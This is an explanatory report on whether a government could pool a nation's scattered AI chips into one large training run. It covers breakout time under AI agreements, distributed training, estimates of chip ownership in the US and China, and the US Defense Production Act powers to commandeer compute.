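# Pooling a nation's dispersed AI chips into one state training run

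## What pooling a nation's chips means

Companies train the most capable AI models in large data centers, where tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, work on one job for weeks or months. Analysts often compare countries by their national chip stock, the sum of all such chips in a country, whoever owns them. Analysts who do this implicitly assume that the chips could work together. In practice, the chips belong to many firms and are spread across many sites. A government that wanted one very large training run would first have to pool them, which means putting chips from several owners and sites to work on one training effort under one direction.

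The upper limit on the chips a nation can use in one training run is its national total. The lower limit is the number at its largest single site, meaning one campus whose chips share a fast local network. For example, one country might have a million chips on ten campuses joined by high-capacity fiber-optic links, while another has a million in several hundred rooms that belong to banks, universities and cloud firms, connected only by the ordinary internet. The first country could probably use most of its chips to train one model. The second might do little better than its largest room allows, at least for the first months.

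The gap between floor and ceiling matters most to people who design or monitor agreements on AI. They use the term "breakout time", which comes from nuclear arms control. The former Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from a bomb, according to *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post. For AI, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in breach of an agreement. For a state with scattered chips, that includes the time needed to take over the sites and connect them, as well as training time.

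A difference of a few months can determine whether a rival can respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. In the base case, a follower that secretly breaks the pause catches up with the halted leader after 12 months. If the follower has as much compute (computing capacity) as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A 100-day training run would use most of those 4.4 months, leaving about five weeks for preparation. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the model treats a country's compute as one quantity, regardless of where the chips are. A follower whose chips match the leader's in total but are dispersed would presumably need longer.

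A state could also build a new data center instead of pooling chips across existing ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest completion of a frontier data center so far at around 4 months, and the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale at 12 months. A state that needs a year to take over its existing sites and lay cable between them might do better to build one new campus, provided it can fill it with chips.

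### What the chips do during a run

A language model consists largely of parameters, a very long list of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these numbers in steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and calculate which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, and how strongly a small change would reduce it. Together, these results form the gradient. The chips then use the gradient to change the parameters slightly, and the next step starts from the updated model. Engineers count the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

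Each training step needs the result of the one before, so extra chips cannot start later steps early. They can only shorten a step or process a larger batch within it. Once a batch is big enough to give a reliable gradient, adding more text to it helps little. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that this threshold, called the critical batch size, grows with roughly the square root of the total training text.

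Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. These models contain sub-networks called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, has 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The total count determines how much memory the model takes up and, in a pool, how much data the sites have to send each other when they combine their gradients.

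Learning to predict large amounts of text in this way is called pretraining, and it is one of three uses that compete for the same chips. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers or sequences of actions, known as rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training then makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. The third is serving users, which means running the finished model for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between serving users and research and training combined. Within research and training, experiments took more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than final training runs did. A state that put all of such a company's chips on one run would take capacity away from its customers and from the researchers who use experiments to work out how to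 set up the run.

These uses place very different demands on the links between sites. Serving users requires hardly any traffic between sites, and rollouts are easy to generate in separate places. Pretraining is hard to distribute because every site must stay synchronized with the others, which is why Epoch AI uses a pure pretraining run as its stress test.

### Many sites under one director

The simplest way to spread pretraining over several sites is data-parallel training, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. The operator divides each batch among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity, and each site computes a gradient from its share. The sites then exchange and combine these gradients and all make the same update, so the copies are identical at the start of the next step. Other methods split the model, placing different layers, or parts of a single calculation,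 on different chips. These methods need much more frequent communication and are normally used within one site.

Companies already split training across sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, Epoch AI reports, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as trained in more than one data center, though the distances are not public. These cases show that the method works, but a single company ran each job, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work across sites that several owners had equipped separately for their own purposes.

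Kryś and colleagues also draw a distinction that policy debates often blur. In their terms, distributed training uses several physically distant pools of compute with a central entity coordinating the work. Decentralized training relies on contributions from a community, with no such entity. INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, is their example of the decentralized kind. (Epoch AI writes "decentralized" for many sites under one company, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed.)

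A state pool is distributed rather than decentralized training, even though its chips start out with many owners. The state therefore avoids some problems that start-ups working on decentralized training face, such as checking strangers' work and handling contributors who leave without notice. The difference also limits what the start-ups' results can prove about a state pool. The decentralized runs that Kryś and colleagues describe reached about 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. They used methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, that let copies of the model train for many steps between exchanges. The resulting models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, and it is unclear how much of the gap was due to the training method. A state aiming at the frontier would want a model hundreds of times larger.

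What a treaty inspector should count also depends on how well distributed training works. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to let many data centers act as one, and warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run. They conclude that monitoring should rely more on tracking chips than on finding secret data centers. If they are right about the technology, the number of chips in a country is close to the number it could use in one run. But if joining many small sites wastes most of their capacity, the national total overstates the danger, and inspectors could learn more from the largest sites and the cables between them.

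### The size of a run

Chips differ widely in speed, so a national total needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. Its important omission for pooling is the network connecting the chips, which can differ completely between two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents.

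The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, which the field abbreviates as FLOP (floating point operations). In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out two ways to find it. One is to count the operations that the model and its training text require. The other starts from the hardware:

**run size = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time**

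Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

Take, as a running example, a state that controls one million H100-equivalents at ten equal sites, 100,000 at each. That is about the fleet of one leading developer: for the end of 2025, the median estimates in Epoch AI's explorer range from roughly 0.6 million for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI. An H100 performs around 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which rounds to 10¹⁵. With 30 percent utilization and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the formula gives:

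10⁶ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast, could roughly double the result.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The pool's run would use 26 times that amount. It still might not be a frontier run, meaning one as large as the largest of its time, because the largest runs have grown since Grok-3. Pooling is the option for a state that has only months, whereas a state with years could do a much larger run by buying new chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* estimates that three years of investment at $244 billion a year would allow a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

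Suppose the state trains a model with 10 trillion parameters, 1 trillion of them active, on batches of 500 million tokens. Sevilla and colleagues count six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. One token then takes 6 × 10¹² operations and one batch takes 3 × 10²¹. The million chips together deliver 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, so a step lasts about 10 seconds. In plain data-parallel training, the ten sites would have to exchange gradients for all 10 trillion parameters every 10 seconds, or about 860,000 times during the run.

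The batch size is near the useful limit. Over 100 days the model would process about 430 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 billion tokens per batch for a run of 2,000 trillion scales down to a critical batch of about 510 million for this run. Doubling the batch would therefore give the sites more time between exchanges but waste arithmetic. The amount of text is less realistic. Llama 4 Behemoth trained on a little over 30 trillion tokens, and a real state program would probably spend much of its compute on reinforcement learning or on generating synthetic data, both of which are easier to spread across sites.

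If the ten sites cannot work together, each can still train its own model with 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 100 days. The state then has ten models, each trained with one-tenth of the pooled run's compute. Whether that difference matters depends on what an agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. One of the ten sites would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours, whereas 16 H100s at the same utilization would need more than six years. A state with even one large site beyond inspectors' reach could therefore exceed the proposed limit without pooling. Pooling becomes decisive when the concern is whether a state could match or overtake the frontier.

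To replace the example's round numbers with those of a real country, an assessor first has to find out who holds the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so the firms that use the chips are often the wrong place to look. The assessor then has to establish whether the state can take control of the chips, and how fast. These two answers determine the number of chips in the formula and when breakout time starts. Only then is it worth asking whether cables and software can join the sites, and how much useful work is lost by joining them, because bandwidth between two campuses is irrelevant if the government can take control of only one.

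## Counting the chips and finding who holds them

A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and most of them publish financial accounts, but the buyers disclose much less. Outside analysts therefore start with chip sales, assign the chips to owners, estimate who uses them, and then look for the sites that house them. Epoch AI publishes figures for sales, owners and users, and a partial list of sites. An assessor can use the same steps for a single country, but each step adds error, and most of the published figures are global.

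### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI tracks five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. It is most confident about Nvidia, which sold about two thirds of the world's capacity. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI divides the company's reported AI chip revenue by estimated prices. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

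Less evidence is available for the other chip designers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, the estimate for Google's chips (TPUs) starts from the earnings commentary of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a guess at what each chip costs to make. The Amazon estimate is based on the known size of a few large data centers, and the Huawei estimate on volumes that third-party analysts report. Most of the resulting 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it.

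Added together, these sales came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but not all of those chips were running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The final buyer may receive the machines weeks later and then need time to install them. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and operation averages one quarter, and about 12 million if it averages two. For a state in a hurry, that gap of 4 to 8 million matters more than the uncertainty about sales, because chips that haven't been installed still need power and a network.

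Retired chips cause a smaller error. Epoch AI leaves them in its cumulative totals, reasoning that recent sales far exceed earlier ones. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but less so for a country that, like China, bought much of its stock early and then lost access to new supplies.

The totals also go out of date quickly. The world stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace holds, the total will pass 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than half the capacity of all Google's TPUs nine months earlier. The ownership figures below are for the end of 2025, so they can still show how concentrated the stock is, but they are not current quantities.

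### Who owns the American chips

Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers' purchases, but it discloses that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the firms using analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft at about 21 percent of the revenue and Meta at 11 percent. It then checks the shares against the firms' investment spending. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to 13 percent. The evidence for AMD is thinner. Epoch AI relies on one research firm's estimate for 2024, carried forward a year, and the interval for Meta's share runs from 30 to 60 percent.

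Mistakes happen at this step too. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for unnamed owners, which had inflated its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that the five American firms often called the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These are shares of the world's chips, not of America's, and they count chips by the owner's nationality rather than by location.

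The table gives a rough national count by applying Epoch AI's shares to a world total of 20 million and adding Epoch's separate estimates for smaller owners. The combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the 71 percent minus the shares of Google and Meta.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 |
| Meta | 2.3 |
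| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| SpaceX (which absorbed the AI developer xAI) | 0.55 |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.1 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.7 |
| All others | 2.5 |

The named American owners hold 15.7 million. The "others" are mostly smaller companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, and many of them are foreign. Depending on how many are American, US owners hold between 15.7 and 18.2 million, so half is at most 9.1 million. Google and the two largest of the next three firms hold at least 9.6 million together. That minimum assumes the three firms hold equal shares, and any uneven split would raise it. A government would therefore need to deal with three companies to reach half of the American-owned stock.

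The number of owners needed to reach nine tenths is less certain, because it depends on how many of the others are American. If none are, the five hyperscalers are just enough. If half are, the US total is about 17 million, and the five hyperscalers plus CoreWeave and SpaceX are enough. If all are, the government would still be about 0.7 million chips short after dealing with all eight named companies, and would have to find the rest among small holders. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, so closing that gap could take a dozen or more further owners, and the last tenth of the stock would probably take more negotiation than the first nine tenths.

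Some of these chips are abroad. Epoch AI began estimating national shares from customs records in October 2026, and its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Applied to the end-2025 total of 20 million, the American share is 14.4 million, about 2.6 million fewer than American firms appear to own. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods and periods. But even if all 2.6 million are at the hyperscalers' foreign sites, the same seven firms would hold about nine tenths of the chips in the United States.

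Which of the two totals counts as the national stock depends on what chips the government can take. The US government may find it easier to take a foreign company's chip in Virginia than an American company's chip in Malaysia.

The list of owners is also changing. Anthropic, an AI developer that has so far rented nearly all its compute, placed orders worth $21 billion for its own TPUs. Broadcom plans to deliver a gigawatt's worth in 2026, which would be roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That would make Anthropic a larger owner than CoreWeave was at the end of 2025.

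### Who uses them

The assessor needs estimates of chip use to work out who would lose what if a government took a cloud company's chips, but these are much less reliable than the estimates of chip sales.

OpenAI's chip count is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed that the data centers it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into chips using the power draw of each Nvidia generation and the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so the estimate is fairly reliable.

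The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo to investors in which its rival OpenAI credited Anthropic with 1.4 gigawatts. From that figure, Epoch AI estimates 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. The estimate therefore has a wide range, from 0.84 to 1.72 million.

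Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips owned by their parent companies, which do not say how they divide them. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of Google's 5 million chips were already running and that DeepMind's share of those was 46 percent, or about 1.6 million chips. That share could be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent. For Meta's lab, Epoch AI assumes about half of the parent's working chips, a choice it calls "vibe-sy", plus a small amount of rented capacity, for a total of 1.0 million. It tracks SpaceXAI's two main data centers directly and puts that company's total at about 0.6 million.

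The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the chips operating worldwide if installation takes one quarter and about half if it takes two. Even the frontier developers therefore left most of the chips sold worldwide to others. According to Epoch AI, the rest serve smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, systems that generate images and sound, biology, robotics, and the recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media.

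Adding owners' figures to users' figures would count some chips twice. For example, Anthropic rents chips from Google, so the same chips appear in Google's total as an owner and in Anthropic's as a user.

### What would stop if a state took the chips

Google's fleet shows how many services a single owner's chips support. Of the roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents it had running at the end of 2025, about half belonged to its cloud business. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that around 1.1 million of that half served outside customers, including Anthropic, and the rest ran DeepMind's models for businesses. Of the other half, about 0.7 million handled work other than DeepMind's, such as advertising, search, translation, maps and self-driving cars. If a state took the whole fleet, customers who rent the chips would lose service at once, and parts of Google's products would stop or fall back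 on simpler methods.

Meta uses roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents to rank posts and advertisements. Its apps could presumably keep working with cruder ranking, but Meta credits these systems with much of its recent growth, and they support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. The half of OpenAI's compute that serves users handles questions from around a billion people, and users would notice within minutes if it were lost.

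Research chips are the easiest to take without disrupting anyone outside the industry. OpenAI used close to 0.9 million H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. Google's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, which implies at least another 0.6 million. Together the three had about 2.5 million, more than twice the million in the running example. These chips are also probably in large clusters already set up for training. Taking them would delay each company's next model.

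Chips awaiting installation seem more available than installed ones, since nobody is using them. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave alone had about 79,000 chips in stock at the end of 2025 because the data centers meant for them were not ready. A state could install such chips where it has spare power or swap them for older ones, but not in time for a run that starts next month.

Displacing a million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at the long-term rental prices of August 2025, which were about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026, raising the cost to $4 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on cloud compute in 2025. The true loss would be higher, because rental prices reflect what the next customer pays in a working market, and a state that took a million chips would remove 6 to 8 percent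 of the world's operating capacity as of the end of 2025. Supply was already tight in 2026, so many displaced customers would find no replacement at any ordinary price. The loss would be especially high if the state took chips that serve users rather than researchers.

### From owners to sites

The final step matters most for pooling, but it has the least complete data. Epoch AI says its register of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI chips. The rest could be in large campuses that the register has missed or in thousands of small rooms.

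The largest sites are better documented. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the largest site in the world held at least 2.4 percent of all chips sold, or 3 to 4 percent of those in operation. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which serves OpenAI, reached about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026.

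Together, those two campuses come close to the one million H100-equivalents that the running example spreads over ten sites, so ten sites is a cautious assumption for the United States. SpaceX planned to expand its Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for the entire example at one site.

Several companies can share control of a single site. At Abilene, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the buildings, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 in Memphis but has agreed to rent all of its capacity, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A government that identified only the chip owners would deal with Oracle at Abilene and SpaceX in Memphis, but it would still have to reach an agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose software and staff run the machines.

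### China's smaller and less certain stock

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 15 percent, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5 percent covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made, and omits smuggled chips. Its estimate of about 10 percent uses customs data to count chips by where they ended up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 15 percent in early 2025, but its dataset covers known supercomputers, not all chips sold. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

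ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* builds the total from its parts, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

| Source of China's compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
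| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Any estimate of what Beijing could pool should exclude the rented chips, mainly because other governments could cut off access to them. Many are in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides to ByteDance. Signal delay over long distances, which makes ChinaTalk doubt the chips' value for large training runs, is a weaker reason. A reader objected that the delay is hardly a barrier, which seems right because a job that runs entirely in Malaysia does not need a fast link to China. Excluding the rented chips leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's customs-based share implies.

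Smuggling accounts for much of the remaining doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reports, and treats that as a minimum because much smuggling goes undetected. Its median estimate is 660,000 and its upper estimate is 1.6 million. Adding this range to about 1.2 million legal and Chinese-made H100-equivalents gives a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. One case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, when American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia hardware. Trade records also hint at smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

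Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could keep one running. The chips' owners also have reason to hold them in small lots and keep them off official lists.

For China, unlike the United States, these data don't show how many owners hold half of the stock. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category, which does not imply state ownership, and has left the breakdown for later. ChinaTalk sorts chips by origin. Neither estimates how many belong to the internet companies, the telecom carriers or local governments. The makers are easier to identify. Huawei produced more than three quarters of the Chinese-made capacity, and Alibaba's chip unit has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equal in capacity to only 70,500 H100s. But a maker's sales show little about who holds the chips now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only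 American developers so far, so the split between research, serving users and other work is equally uncertain for China.

Pooling would naturally begin with idle data centers, because taking them displaces nobody. Neither organization measures how much Chinese capacity stands unused. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated China's compute from what the country's AI models need for training and serving, and also got about 2.8 million. That match between supply and need suggests few chips are idle, but the ranges are so wide that a million could easily be unused. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made and warns that this may be wrong, so some chips may never have left the warehouse. Electricity records would be better evidence than either method, since a data center that draws a small fraction of its rated power is mostly idle.

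An official Chinese total may exist. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it is for 8-bit. The commenter does not specify the precision or whether the total includes smuggled chips.

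On any of these counts, the running example would take a far larger share of China's chips than of America's. A million H100-equivalents was about 7 percent of the chips on American soil at the end of 2025, but more than half of the central estimates for China. New supply will not quickly change that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Unless a large share of China's chips really is idle, Beijing would have to take chips that companies were using to train models and serve customers.

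The government could soften the loss by leaving H20s to serve users and taking other chips for training. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. The chips do arithmetic so slowly that all of them together count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but their fast memory makes them well suited to running finished models. Leaving them out of training would give up about an eighth of the capacity inside the country.

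## Taking control of the chips in the United States

For a 100-day run, the US government would need to use other people's chips, along with electricity, cooling and the engineers who keep the machines working, but it would not have to own any of these. This matters because American law gives the government strong powers to make a firm serve it before other customers but, in peacetime, weak powers to take the firm's property.

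The power to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders dates from the Korean War, when Congress passed *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The act gave the president powers over industry in seven titles, three of which remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III financial incentives, and Title VII supporting powers, including the power to demand information.

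A government planning a pool would probably first use its power to demand information from companies. President Biden relied on this power when he ordered AI developers to report on their training runs. The government could also use it to make every large chip owner disclose its chips, tenants and network equipment at each site, which would fill most of the gaps in outside estimates.

### Renting, and paying for new supply

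The mildest tool is an ordinary contract. Any agency with money from Congress can rent chips, and renting the running example's million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost $4 billion to $5 billion at 2026 prices. Owners do rent out entire sites, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. An owner who signs has nothing to contest, but a rival bidder could protest to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal contract awards. A protest can halt work for up to 100 days, as long as the run itself, unless the agency overrides the halt because its need is urgent.

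Existing tenants are the bigger obstacle. An owner who removes a tenant to make room for the government breaks a contract and owes damages. A government that relies on consent therefore gets only unused capacity, and little capacity was free in 2026.

Title III lets the government enlarge the supply through loans, purchases and purchase commitments. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Act, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). They could eventually help owners whose chips sit in warehouses for lack of electricity, but they don't let the government use anyone's chips. In October Trump took a similar step for petroleum, again to offer financial incentives (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

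Such funding takes time to produce results. An energy adviser quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* expects refinery units to need months to return to service, and new substations are unlikely to come faster. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Title III purchases and commitments above $50 million to fix a single industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. Rent for the million chips would exceed that amount in little more than a day.

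### Priority orders

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) lets the president require a firm to accept an order he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, and to fill it before any other. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the government relies heavily on this power and already uses it to buy software and IT services.

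By executive order, the president has delegated priority orders for most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department. The Defense, Energy or Homeland Security Department confirms that a program serves national defense, and federal buyers then attach a priority rating to individual contracts. Commerce's rules give a supplier at most about three weeks to accept or reject a rated order, and less in an emergency.

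If the Pentagon sent Oracle a rated order for 100,000 H100-equivalents at the Stargate site in Abilene for 100 days, Oracle would have to displace OpenAI's work. Oracle would keep its chips and run them with its own staff, and the government would use them as a tenant. Oracle could not charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders. OpenAI could not recover damages from Oracle, because Congress protected firms that comply from liability, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An owner worried about lawsuits from tenants may therefore prefer a compulsory order to a voluntary deal.

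All this assumes that the Act covers rented computing, which its text supports. The ordering power covers all "contracts or orders" except employment contracts, and doesn't require the firm to deliver a physical product. The power to allocate goes further, extending to materials, services and facilities, and the Act defines facilities to include services relating to the use of a building. Chip time in a data center very likely falls under at least one of these terms.

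A firm could better object that it does not sell chip time. Commerce's default rules let a firm reject an order for a service it does not perform. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave could hardly make this objection, since they rent out computers. Together they owned about 7.75 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Some of those chips are abroad and some run the firms' own products, but the running example needs only an eighth of the total. Meta would have a better case because it uses its chips mainly for its own apps and research. Commerce can set its default rule aside, but Meta could then ask a court whether Congress meant to make a firm sell something it does not offer.

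A person who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a cloud company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and it doesn't have to post a bond to do so. A firm that defied the court would face contempt proceedings.

The government cannot order engineers to stay in their jobs, because Congress exempted employment contracts from such orders. Resignations could delay a pool even if every chip owner complied. Resignations would do the most damage at firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees understand the training software.

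### Allocation

The same section lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Allocation lets the government decide how to divide a whole supply among users, whereas a priority order concerns one contract.

Commerce's rules provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a firm to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A directive requires it to take or avoid a particular action, and an allotment caps how much of something it may use. To create the pool, Commerce could have each large cloud company set aside a tenth of its capacity, direct it to keep that tenth in a few large blocks, and limit new leases to other customers. The orders could also cover changes that an ordinary tenant has no right to demand, such as new network equipment between buildings.

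The government used its allocation power in the Korean War to divide copper, aluminum and other materials between military and civilian producers. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Otherwise the government has hardly used it since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. A cloud company that challenged an allocation order would be contesting a broadly worded statute that few courts have interpreted.

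Congress barred the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds both that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting the defense need would otherwise disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Act requires these findings only for control of general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I, so a rated order to one cloud company would not need them. A nationwide scheme for dividing up AI chips probably would, and in the tight market of 2026 the president could make both findings without much difficulty.

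Read literally, the Act's text on allocation might let the government take over a site completely by allocating the entire facility to itself. But the original Act had a separate title for requisition, with its own procedures, so a court could reasonably infer that Congress did not regard allocation as another way to take possession. The government's case gets weaker as an order moves from buying a service toward running the owner's business.

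### An Act with an expiry date

Title I is temporary, and Congress has recently been renewing it for weeks rather than years. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended it to December 11 as part of a stopgap funding bill. Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. He used the Act for petroleum on October 22, after the old deadline, which is consistent with the extension having become law.

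In early December the White House was preparing for another stopgap funding bill, to March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). More funding would not automatically extend the Act, because Congress has to change the Act's expiration date each time. If that date passes, the government loses the power to issue new priority orders for chips. Its separate power to prioritize domestic energy supplies would remain, so it could still speed up transformer deliveries to a data center.

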